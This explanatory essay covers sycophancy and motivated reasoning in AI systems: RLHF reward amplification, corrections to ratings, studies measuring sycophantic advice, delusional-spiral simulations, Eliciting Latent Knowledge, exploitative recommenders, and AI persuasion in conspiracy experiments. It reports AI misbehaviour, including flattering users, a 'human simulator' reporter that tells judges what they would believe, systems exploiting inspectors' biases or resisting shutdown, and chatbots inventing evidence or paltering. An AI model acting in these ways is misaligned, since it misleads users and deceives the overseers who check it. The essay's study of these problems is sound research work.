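In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare an assistant's answers to the same question. A separate reward model learns to predict which answers they will prefer and scores each one. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores. A score doesn't show why raters liked an answer, so if they liked it partly because it told them what they wanted to hear, the assistant learns to do that as well as to be accurate.

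Suppose that raters approve of a welcome but false answer 60% of the time, and of an unwelcome but true one 45% of the time. The odds of approval are then about 1.8 times as high for the false answer (1.5 to 1) as for the true one (about 0.82 to 1). Suppose also that the reward model uses the logarithm of these odds as its score, and that the assistant initially gives each answer half the time.

Post-training multiplies an answer's old probability by exp(reward / β), where a smaller β lets the assistant move further from the base model. If β is 1, the raters' 15-point difference in approval raises the odds of the false answer by a factor of 1.8, and the assistant gives it 65% of the time. If β is 1/3, the factor is 1.8 cubed, or about 6, and the assistant gives the false answer 86% of the time.

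*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that this amplification depends on whether answers that agree with a user's false belief tend to earn more reward than answers that correct it. The effect is small when the model is already sure of its answer whatever the user believes, because it then produces few agreeing answers for training to favour.

More training can also reverse the effect. Suppose raters compare one correction with ten answers that agree with the user. They prefer each of nine answers to the correction 55% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is badly written, only 5% of the time. The tenth answer pulls the average reward for agreeing below the reward for correcting, so light training makes the assistant agree slightly less. Heavier training makes it agree more, because it stops giving the bad answer and gives the other nine more often.

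Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply by asking "Are you sure?" For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

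They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward model scored agreement above correction, and less sycophantic on the others, which were the majority. Learning from ratings therefore doesn't always increase sycophancy.

### Why raters might favour agreement

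A preference for agreement need not come from motivated reasoning. A rater may choose the kinder answer without believing it, or may share the user's misconception and honestly think the agreeing answer is correct. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia mention both possibilities. They also cite work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. All three causes raise the score of a welcome answer, but they call for different remedies. Better information may be enough to correct a rater who is honestly mistaken, while a motivated reasoner like the coffee drinker might discount it.

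Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question rates the answers, as happens when chatbot users click a thumbs-up button. An outside rater may not share the user's misconception, and may also have less at stake, which would reduce motivated reasoning. The researchers did not test the conjecture, but a developer could test it by having users and outside raters rate the same answers.

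### Correcting the ratings

Suppose a developer knows that a wish raises approval of the welcome false answer by 25 percentage points and doesn't affect approval of the true one. Subtracting those points lowers the false answer's approval from 60% to 35%, below the true answer's 45%, so training now favours the true answer. With β at 1/3, the assistant would give the false answer about 22% of the time instead of 86%.

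This correction depends on the accuracy of the 25-point estimate. If the developer estimates the effect at 10 points, the false answer still leads by 50% to 45%, and training still favours it. The ranking reverses only if the estimate is above 15 points.

Overestimating how much raters' wishes affect their ratings also does harm. Suppose that on another question the welcome answer is true, and raters approve of it 65% of the time, compared with 45% for an unwelcome falsehood. If the wish adds 10 points, subtracting them leaves the true answer ahead, 55% to 45%. Subtracting 25 points instead lowers it to 40%, below the falsehood. An assistant trained on many such corrections could learn to contradict people when they are right.

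One possible estimate comes from Thaler's experiment, where wishes shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.2. Correcting for this would lower the false answer in the first example from 60% to about 56% and raise the true one from 45% to about 50%, so the false answer would still score higher. The factor may not apply to ratings of a chatbot's answers, but no better figure seems to be available.

Even a perfect correction for raters' motives would leave their honest mistakes in place. Raters who want the truth but have read only misleading reports about coffee will still prefer a misleading answer about it.

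Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose a correction that doesn't require knowing why raters favour agreement. When an answer agrees with a user's false belief, the correction subtracts a penalty from its score that is just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. In the original example, a penalty of about 0.61, the difference between the two scores, would keep the false answer at 50%. They prove that this correction changes the trained assistant as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

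The penalty keeps sycophancy at the base model's level rather than removing it. The developer must also know which of the users' beliefs are false and be able to detect agreement reliably. Agreement is hard to detect when an answer supports a user through selective emphasis.

### How often assistants side with users

Measuring sycophancy requires separating it from ordinary error. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes a test that asks each question twice, once on its own and once with a user's wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is X". If a model gets 20% of the questions wrong on their own and 35% wrong with the belief added, the belief accounts for the extra 15 points. The test works only for questions with known answers.

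Researchers can compare a model's personal advice with that of human advisers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on three sets of requests. They measured how often a model explicitly approved of the user's actions, as a share of the answers that clearly approved or disapproved.

On general requests for advice, the models' approval rate was on average 47% higher than human advisers'. The second set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts where the forum had blamed the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The third set described harmful or dishonest actions, and the models approved of 47% of them. The human judgements came mainly from American internet users and newspaper columnists, so they show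 what such people tend to say, not what is right. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

According to *When the market asks no price*, models tested on a benchmark called ELEPHANT affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases. A model that supports whichever person is asking can't be right both times, so the test reveals a bias without requiring the researcher to decide who was right or rely on a forum's verdict, which can be wrong. It resembles the test in which people imagine that a study had found the opposite.

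Ratings are not the only influence on how a model balances honesty against kindness. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, studied this balance with a mathematical model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In a typical scene, someone has baked a terrible cake and asks a friend what he thinks. The model assumes that the friend chooses his words by their total value:

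value = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

The last term is how well the words convey the impression the speaker wants to give, for instance that he is both honest and kind. People who want to be both tend to choose indirect wording, such as "not amazing". The researchers asked language models what a speaker would say in such scenes and worked out which weights best explained the answers.

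Murthy and Qian (2025), in a post about *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, report that reasoning models usually put information first. When told to make someone feel good rather than inform them, every family of models they tested shifted to a sycophantic pattern. They also trained two small open models, which put more weight on information after training on synthetic preference data than after training on data from human raters that emphasised helpfulness and harmlessness. But the choice of starting model had a more lasting effect than the preference data. A developer who corrects the ratings may therefore still have a sycophantic assistant.

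### What sycophancy does to users

Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments on how sycophantic advice affects people. In one, 804 participants read about a quarrel, imagined being the person asking for advice, and read a reply that either supported that person or did not. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers made the chatbot sycophantic for only some participants. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic version, on scales from 1 to 7.

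| | Imagined quarrel | Participant's own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. The 2026 version of the study, published in *Science*, covers three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. Cheng and colleagues also report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The experiments measured what participants said they would do, not whether they later apologised.

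The quality ratings in the last row of the table matter most for training. If a developer used them as feedback, the assistant would learn to give the advice that made people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. Participants' preference for that advice may partly reflect motivated reasoning, since most people would like to hear that they were in the right. But the preference was about as large when participants only imagined the quarrel, so a personal stake may not fully explain it.

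### How sycophancy can mislead an ideal reasoner

A sycophantic assistant can mislead even a user who reasons well. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who follows Bayes' rule exactly and has no preferred answer. They wanted to explain why some people became certain of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. One group has documented almost 300 such cases.

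Applied to coffee, the simulation works as follows. Coffee is in fact harmless, and the user starts at 50%. In each of 100 rounds, four things happen:

1. The user says whether she thinks coffee is harmless. The more confident she is of an answer, the more likely she is to give it.
2. The chatbot looks at two new findings. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
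3. The chatbot tells her about one finding. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic one says whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just given, and makes up a result if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reported finding has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (60/40), so a user who starts from even odds needs twelve more findings against coffee than for it to be 99% sure that it is harmful. Chandra and colleagues counted how often the user became that sure of the false answer in 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy. She almost never did with an impartial chatbot, but did half the time with one that was sycophantic in every round, because her belief followed whichever opinion she expressed first. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of rounds misled her significantly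 more often than an impartial one.

Forbidding the chatbot to make things up helped but did not solve the problem. If the user says that coffee is harmful, an impartial chatbot gives her a finding that agrees with her 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot limited to true findings can give her one whenever at least one of its two findings agrees, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). Everything it tells her is true, but she assumes the finding was picked at random when it was chosen to agree with her.

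Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often it was. She was misled less often, but when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds, she was still misled more often than with an impartial one. At higher rates of sycophancy, she noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. Combining the two remedies did not remove the effect either. A chatbot limited to true findings misled the informed user more often than one that made things up, probably because selective use of true findings is harder to detect.

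Together, the user and the chatbot produce something like motivated reasoning, although neither wants coffee to be harmful. The chatbot selects evidence that supports her current opinion, as a motivated reasoner selects evidence that supports a preferred one. Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, we shouldn't be surprised that people are too. But the simulated user hears about coffee only from the chatbot, whereas a real person can read a newspaper or ask a doctor. The simulation shows that the effect can occur without bad reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often the effect occurs in people.

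*Technological folie à deux*, another simulation study, included a user who did show motivated reasoning and confirmation bias. Each conversation began with the user suspecting that colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch, and the researchers tracked how paranoid the user and the chatbot became. Language models played both, so the result depends on how realistically a model can simulate a biased person.

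### Using a model of the judge to correct feedback

An estimate of 25 points is a very simple model of a judge. Lang and Forré (2025) develop a more general one in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They begin with an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it seemed to be holding the ball, and people rated it highly. A developer who knew what the raters believed could treat the high rating as approval of grasping, and reward the robot only when it really grasped the ball.

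Lang and Forré describe each outcome by its features, such as whether the hand holds the ball. The rating depends on the features the judge thinks are there, while the real value to her depends on those that are:

rating = sum over features of (how far she believes it is present × how much she values it)

real value = sum over features of (how far it is present × how much she values it)

If the developer knows what a rater believes, the developer can infer what she values from her ratings and then calculate an output's real value to her. Suppose a programmer gives a working piece of code a score of 1. She gives another working piece a score of −4 because she notices a security flaw, so a flaw is worth −5 to her. She then gives 1 to a third piece because she misses its flaw. The developer can correct that score to its real value to her, 1 − 5 = −4.

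This works only because she noticed one flaw. If she had never noticed any, her ratings would be consistent with her placing any value on flaws, even a positive one, and an assistant trained on the result might learn to add them. Lang and Forré prove that the developer can recover the judge's values, even if she is wrong about some of the examples she rates, as long as her beliefs about them are varied enough to cover every feature that matters.

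Motivated reasoning makes this method harder to use because the coffee drinker's wish affects how sound she thinks a study is, whereas the programmer's values don't affect whether she sees a flaw. If the coffee drinker approves of a summary that calls coffee harmless, she may value accuracy and wrongly believe the summary is accurate, or she may value the conclusion itself. The developer should reward accuracy in the first case, but can't tell from the coffee drinker's behaviour alone which case applies. Lang and Forré avoid this difficulty by assuming that the developer already knows how the judge forms her beliefs.

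They recognise that nobody has an exact model of a judge, and prove that a broader model can be enough if it can represent everything the exact one can. To build one, they suggest using a capable AI model to represent what is really there, and a second version of it to represent what the judge would see. The second version could be an earlier, less capable stage of the same model, or the same model told to think like a typical human evaluator. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and ran no experiments.

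Liu and colleagues found that models expected people to choose more rationally than people actually did. A model that made the same mistake about raters would underestimate their bias, so the correction for that bias would be too small.

### Using a model of the judge to please the judge

A system that can predict a judge's mistakes can also repeat them to earn her approval. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes this danger. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A thief could steal the diamond and make the camera show it still in place. The system might contain the information that the diamond was gone, but a person looking at the camera image would be unable to tell.

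The developer wants to train a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions about what the system knows. Training could produce a reporter that translates this knowledge into honest answers. It could also produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person looking at the same evidence would believe and gives that as its answer. In the terms used for the coffee drinker, the human simulator asserts as true a belief that it should attribute to the judge.

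Suppose a judge marks answers to 100 questions and is right about 90 of them. The truthful reporter agrees with her on 90, while the simulator agrees on all 100 and earns the higher reward. If the developer finds and removes the ten questions she got wrong, both reporters earn the same reward, because they differ only on questions where the judge would be wrong, and the training data no longer contains any.

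One reply is to keep such questions and mark them correctly. The developer could choose questions with known answers that many people get wrong because they dislike the answer. A system that simulates the ordinary judge would then lose reward. However, the system might learn to imitate a better judge, such as the developer who wrote the correct answers, and still repeat that person's errors on questions nobody has checked. This reply probably works better for motivated reasoning than for the stolen diamond. People often get questions about politics or health wrong because they don't want to accept the available evidence, so a developer can find many such questions to use.

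The 2021 report also considers rewarding simpler or faster reporters, in the hope that simulating a person takes more work than telling the truth. But it describes situations in which the simulator would be easier to learn, and it leaves the problem open. Motivated reasoning may be one of these situations, because "agree with what the user hopes" is a short rule that takes less work to follow than finding out whether coffee is harmful.

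Researchers could also try to read the system's knowledge from its internal activity. Lang and Forré cite studies in which probes sometimes detected whether a statement was true even when the model's output was wrong. But a probe trained on a judge's labels has the same problem as a reporter, since it may learn to detect what the judge would accept rather than what is true.

Other proposals try to improve or replace the human judge. Lang and Forré cite research in which model-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. This should help judges who lack time or skill, but a motivated judge may dismiss criticism she dislikes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia see their results as support for replacing human ratings with written rules or AI graders. AI graders lack a human judge's personal stake in the answer, but they can still miss motivated reasoning,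 as the AI evaluator in Howe and Carroll's experiment sometimes did.

### Learning a bias without recognising it

A system can learn motivated reasoning from raters even if it has no concept of it. The reward model in the example with approval rates of 60% and 45% only has to detect that an answer agrees with the user, and to learn that such answers tend to get higher ratings. It doesn't have to represent the raters as biased, or the preference as a mistake.

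Removing every description of motivated reasoning from the training text would not change those ratings. The assistant could still learn to assert conclusions that raters like, look harder for faults in studies that raters dislike, and praise users for doing the same. It might also be worse at explaining what was wrong with its answers, because it would have learned to agree with people without learning why their approval can be misleading.

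Knowing about the bias is not enough to prevent this, because a human simulator represents the judge's errors accurately and still repeats them. But to correct for motive, the developer or another system must recognise that it is a bias. For example, subtracting 25 points from a rating requires some reason to think that a wish has raised it.

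## When knowledge of a person's biases helps them and when it is used against them

A developer who knows how raters' wishes distort their judgements can correct the ratings, but an assistant can use the same knowledge to win their approval. A system that deals with people directly can also use such knowledge to help or exploit them. If it knows that the coffee drinker gives unwelcome reports half the weight they deserve, it could help her read them fairly or use her bias to sell her more coffee.

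*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) argues that it is more dangerous for an AI system to learn people's irrationalities than to learn their values. A system that has learned only a person's values has to offer her some of what she values to achieve its goal, while one that has learned only her irrationalities can exploit them and give her nothing in return.

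### A recommender that knows the viewer's weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with a simulated system that recommends one video a day from 1,000 new ones. It earns a reward of 1 if the user watches to the end and 0 if she doesn't. Each video has five numbers between 0 and 1 for its content, such as genre and story, and five more for its tricks, such as cliff-hangers. Each user has five matching numbers for her tastes and five for the tricks that work on her.

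Let Δ_R be the distance between the video's content and her tastes, and Δ_p the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses. The probability that she watches to the end is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

and the benefit to her of watching is

10 − 100Δ_R²

A day when she skips the video counts as zero, because she does something else instead. Watching is therefore worth her time only if Δ_R² is below 0.1. The tricks affect whether she watches but not what she gets out of it.

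In a simulation of 150 users, one system had complete information about each user and chose videos to maximise viewing. Users watched about 77% of its videos, with an average benefit of about −2.4. Another system always chose the video closest to the user's tastes. Users watched only 46% of its videos, but the average benefit was about +3.

The formulas explain most of this difference. For a user to watch 77% of the time, Δ_R² and Δ_p² must add up to about 0.26. Tastes and weaknesses count equally towards viewing, so about half of that, 0.13, comes from a mismatch with her tastes. Each video she watches is then worth 10 − 13 = −3, or about −2.3 a day counting skipped videos as zero. The other system's videos are worth about 6.5 each when she watches them, but she skips more than half because their tricks don't work on her.

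Withholding information about her weaknesses from a system that maximised viewing only delayed the harm. A system that started with only her tastes did the least damage at first, but the damage grew as it learned her weaknesses from what she watched. One that started with only her weaknesses did the most damage at first, then less as it learned her tastes. Both moved towards −2.4. In this model, then, knowledge of irrationality is more dangerous early on, but the system's reward matters more in the long run.

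### A use of bias that the model leaves out

The system that served the user's tastes never took her weaknesses into account, so the simulation cannot show whether knowing them could have helped her. Suppose that one day's selection includes these three videos, with illustrative figures:

| Video | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance she watches | Benefit if she does | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
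| A | 0.03 | 0.80 | 44% | 7 | 3.1 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 71% | 6 | 4.3 |
| C | 0.13 | 0.13 | 77% | −3 | −2.3 |

The system that maximises viewing picks C, and the system that considers only her tastes picks A. A system that used everything it knew to maximise her expected benefit would pick B, which she enjoys almost as much as A and is much more likely to finish. The first and last systems differ only in their goals, so the same knowledge of her weaknesses leaves her worse off with the first and better off with the last.

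Video B still influences her through tricks she may not have noticed and might object to if she did. The model doesn't count this as a harm, but Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge that real people may suffer from knowing or suspecting that a system is exploiting them. The model also doesn't include beliefs. Its users watch things they don't enjoy without convincing themselves that they enjoy them, so it applies to motivated reasoning only by analogy.

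### The case for systems that model people as little as possible

Gorman and Armstrong recommend that a system learn values directly, instead of learning biases and inferring values from behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant had gone further in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), where they urged researchers to put more effort into designing artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work) that does not rely on models of people at all.

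One argument against having an AI system model people is that this can make the system's work harder to check. Suppose a system designs a transport network for a new city, and human inspectors approve the design. Their approval is good evidence for the design if the system models only transport. If it also models what inspectors like, the design may look good to them without being good.

If an AI system uses its knowledge of inspectors' biases to get bad designs approved, their approval becomes weaker evidence that a design is good. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all possible designs are good, and that inspectors approve 90% of good designs and 20% of bad ones. The probability that an approved design is good is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If the system knows the inspectors well enough to get 80% of bad designs approved, the probability falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. Kumar and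 Garrabrant compare this problem to studying past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of what the student knows.

The second argument is that if a programming error gives a system the wrong goal, the worst results are likely to be those that draw on knowledge of people. A system with a good psychological model could work out which of its actions people would overlook and how to talk them out of switching it off. Kumar and Garrabrant think a small change to the design could turn modelling people into manipulating them. They also worry that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

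An AI system without a model of people is hard to instruct, because instructions always leave out things that any person would take for granted. Avoiding such models completely may not be possible, since a transport network is for people to use, and even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it. Human oversight makes avoiding them harder, because if people check how a system reasons as well as its results, the system learns something about the people checking.

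The proposal suits some tasks much better than others. A system that predicts the shapes of proteins needs to know almost nothing about human psychology, and leaving it out would make the system's results easier to trust. A health adviser needs that knowledge to do its job. It would also be hard to leave out of an adviser built from a language model, which has learned about people from their writing. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves say that a system trained on human text is much more likely to develop models of humans than one trained in a computer-generated world.

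They also think a developer should decide early whether to model humans, because it is worth doing only if it is done very well. This counts against a system that learns about people's weaknesses by accident, as the recommender did, while nobody works on its understanding of what those people want.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

If motives made people immune to evidence, a system would need to work on their motives to change their minds. Many psychologists have explained belief in conspiracy theories in roughly this way, arguing that the theories meet a need for certainty, control or belonging and that believers use motivated reasoning to protect them.

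Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether evidence could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo received the person's answer and their confidence in the theory on a scale from 0 to 100, then tried to talk them out of it in a three-round conversation that lasted about eight minutes. Other participants discussed an unrelated subject with the model.

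In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more, a reduction of about 20%. In the first experiment, 27% of those who had discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect had not measurably faded after two months.

It was smaller, but still about 6 points, for people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world. This fits Kunda's account, in which the facts limit how far a wish can bias a conclusion. Importance is only a rough stand-in for motive, though, since people may also call a theory important because they have read a lot about it.

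Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who studies conspiracy theories, says in the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that the results do not overturn the psychological explanations for conspiracy beliefs. Most participants still believed their theory afterwards, and the needs that had attracted them to it were still there. He compared a conspiracy theory to junk food, which leaves people hungry. If he is right, a person could give up one theory and later find another that meets the same need. The participants' belief in other conspiracy theories also fell slightly, which is some evidence against this.

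Later studies extended the result to beliefs with more obvious motives. After the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, some Democrats thought it had been faked and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. In the days that followed, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 789 people, reported in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. A conversation with a chatbot about the event reduced conspiracy beliefs more than an unrelated conversation or a fact sheet did, by 0.38 standard deviations. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, report a reduction in beliefs that draw on centuries of prejudice.

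### Talking people into them

The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory of their own choosing. A chatbot argued either for or against the theory, and in most of the experiments its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

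| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory it was told to promote, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The truth had one advantage in the first experiment, where arguing against a theory was more likely than arguing for it to change someone's belief by 40 points or more (16% of people, compared with 7%).

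People's own impressions did little to protect them. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than those against it and said they had learned more from them, perhaps partly because the chatbot was agreeing with something they already half believed.

Requiring the model to make only true claims cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two thirds. In 15% of those conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. But when it did argue for the theory using only true claims, it still raised belief by *paltering*. This means misleading someone with true statements, for instance by emphasising suspicious details and leaving out their innocent explanations. A motivated reasoner does much the same to herself, and checking each sentence on its own would reveal nothing wrong in either case.

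### Persuading better than experts

The conspiracy experiments compared AI with no persuasion or with other AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, using 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on British policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

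Ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points compared with a conversation about a different topic. Champion debaters, who had time to prepare and could win up to £1,000, shifted them by 8.3 points, and AI by 4.6 points more than that. Professional fundraisers did slightly worse than the debaters. The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they remained about 4 points behind.

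The AI's lead over human debaters in shifting opinions disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at a debater's speed and length. It normally sent almost 300 words at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The limit reduced the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how far they shifted opinions. The average number of accurate claims explained only 75%, so persuasion seems to have depended on the quantity of information, whether or not it was true.

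This last result rests on 13 group averages, and one comparison fits it poorly. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims but were not measurably more persuasive.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for fundraisers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect and the effect on donations were no longer detectable. The effect of the conspiracy dialogues had faded much less, but the follow-up came after only two months, and a question such as whether the moon landing was faked has a factual answer, which policy questions often lack.

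### Whether facts or motives did the work

Nearly all the evidence suggests that facts changed people's minds. In *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories in eight ways. It still reduced belief when it offered information without trying to persuade, and when it kept its answers short. It failed only when it tried to persuade people without counterevidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the conversations also work when people think the chatbot is human, so the effect does not depend on people believing that machines are impartial.

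In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' study said they had relied mainly on stories, on the other person's values, or on listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than those led by information. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, so differences between the people who chose each one could have affected the comparison.

The chatbots in the first conspiracy experiments had each person's stated reasons for their belief, which are different from the person's motive. A man may say that he doubts the moon landing because the flag seems to move, when his motive is that he enjoys seeing through things other people accept. A chatbot can explain the flag without being told about this motive, because his stated reason is enough to choose the right facts.

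None of these experiments isolated the effect of knowing a person's motive. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that telling models to use psychological tactics, such as claiming authority or creating a sense of scarcity, made them more persuasive. But the listeners were also language models, which have no health or reputation to protect. A direct test would give two chatbots the same facts and tell only one what the person hopes is true. Researchers could then measure how much this knowledge helps when the chatbot argues for the truth and when it argues against it.

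Until someone runs that test, the results are evidence against the idea that a system must understand people's motives to persuade them, whether to help or harm them. The results are less informative about motivated reasoners who may protect a belief by avoiding the conversation, because everyone in these studies had agreed to take part.

### A patient who dismisses a test result

Suppose a screening test suggests a man has a serious disease. Before the test, his chance of having it was 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The result has a likelihood ratio of 11, which raises his odds to 11 to 99, a probability of 10%. A scan would settle the question. These figures are invented.

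The man tells a health chatbot that he won't bother with the scan because he feels well, the laboratory may have mixed up the samples, and these tests are often wrong. Last year he accepted a normal result from the same laboratory without question. If he gives unwelcome evidence half its weight, as the coffee drinker does, he multiplies his odds by about 3.3 instead of 11 and ends at a probability of 3%.

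A chatbot with no model of motive treats each of his objections as a gap in his knowledge. It explains that people with the disease often feel well at first, that laboratories seldom mix up samples, and that one in ten people with his result has the disease, and it assumes he will then put his own chance at 10%. If he raises a new objection, it answers that too. The persuasion experiments suggest that this may work quite often. When it fails, the chatbot can't identify the reason and may keep supplying facts that he discounts in the same way.

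A chatbot could exploit his motive to push him towards the scan or away from it. If it is run by a clinic that sells scans, it might use his fear of leaving his children without a father and tell him that only one appointment is left. If it is run by an insurer that would have to pay for the scan, it might reassure him by saying, truthfully, that laboratories make mistakes, that most people with his result are healthy, and that many of these scans find nothing. He wants to hear this, so he goes home without booking.

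It could also deceive him for his own good. A chatbot that knows he halves the weight of bad news could compensate by exaggerating the result, presenting it as evidence with a ratio of 121. An unbiased person would conclude that the risk was 55%. He takes the square root of 121, multiplies his odds by 11 and arrives at the correct figure of 10%, but only because the chatbot lied to him.

A chatbot that openly takes his motive into account could tell him that he has raised three doubts about this result and none about last year's normal one. It could ask whether he would have suspected a mix-up if this result had been normal. It would say that most people would find such a result frightening, that he is probably healthy, and that the one-in-ten risk already allows for how often the test is wrong. Then it would ask whether there is something it doesn't know, and leave the decision to him.

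This answer describes how he has treated two results differently, without asserting why. He may have a good reason, such as an earlier false alarm from the same test, and the question gives him a chance to mention it.

### Whether the method would survive disclosure

One way to separate these approaches is to ask whether each would still work if the man knew exactly what the chatbot was doing and why. The exaggerated figure would fail because he would no longer believe it. The insurer's reassurance would also fail if the chatbot had to say that it had left out the reasons for having the scan. The open approach would be just as effective, because he already knows how it works.

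Some exploitation would still work after disclosure. A frightening story can frighten someone who knows why he is hearing it, and a cliff-hanger can keep a viewer watching even if she recognises the trick. A second necessary condition is therefore that the person would accept the method once they understood it. The viewer might agree to cliff-hangers that keep her watching films she enjoys, like video B, but would have no reason to agree to them for video C. The man could also consent in advance by asking the chatbot to tell him whenever he seems to be explaining away bad news.

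There is some evidence that honest persuasion meets the first condition. *Just the facts* found that the conversations still reduced conspiracy beliefs when people knew the AI was trying to change their minds. People were told the aim but not every detail of the method.

The experiments in which a chatbot promoted conspiracy theories come closer to a full test. Afterwards, a second chatbot told people which of the first one's claims were false. In the first experiment, this left their belief almost 6 points lower than when they had started. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues later gave people a similar corrective conversation after the chatbot had used mostly accurate arguments against a theory, and the effect of those arguments remained. The second chatbot also supplied new evidence, however, so learning about the deception may not by itself explain why the beliefs it had produced collapsed.

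Before the experiments began, the consent form warned participants that the information they would see might be inaccurate, but the chatbots still misled them. A vague warning like this is not enough, and a useful disclosure must specify which claims are doubtful and what the system has left out.

The quantity of information is a harder case. Nobody can check 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no connection between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt lied to. A chatbot could admit that it was giving people more claims than they could check and still persuade them. It would help the man with the test result more by giving him the two or three facts most relevant to his decision and a way to check them.

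### The objection of paternalism

Even an open approach can seem patronising. The man asked about a test, not about how he deals with bad news. He is an adult and may have decided he would rather not know. Some people value a few untroubled years more than an early diagnosis. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that his refusal alone does not show whether he is underestimating the risk or has understood it and decided against the test.

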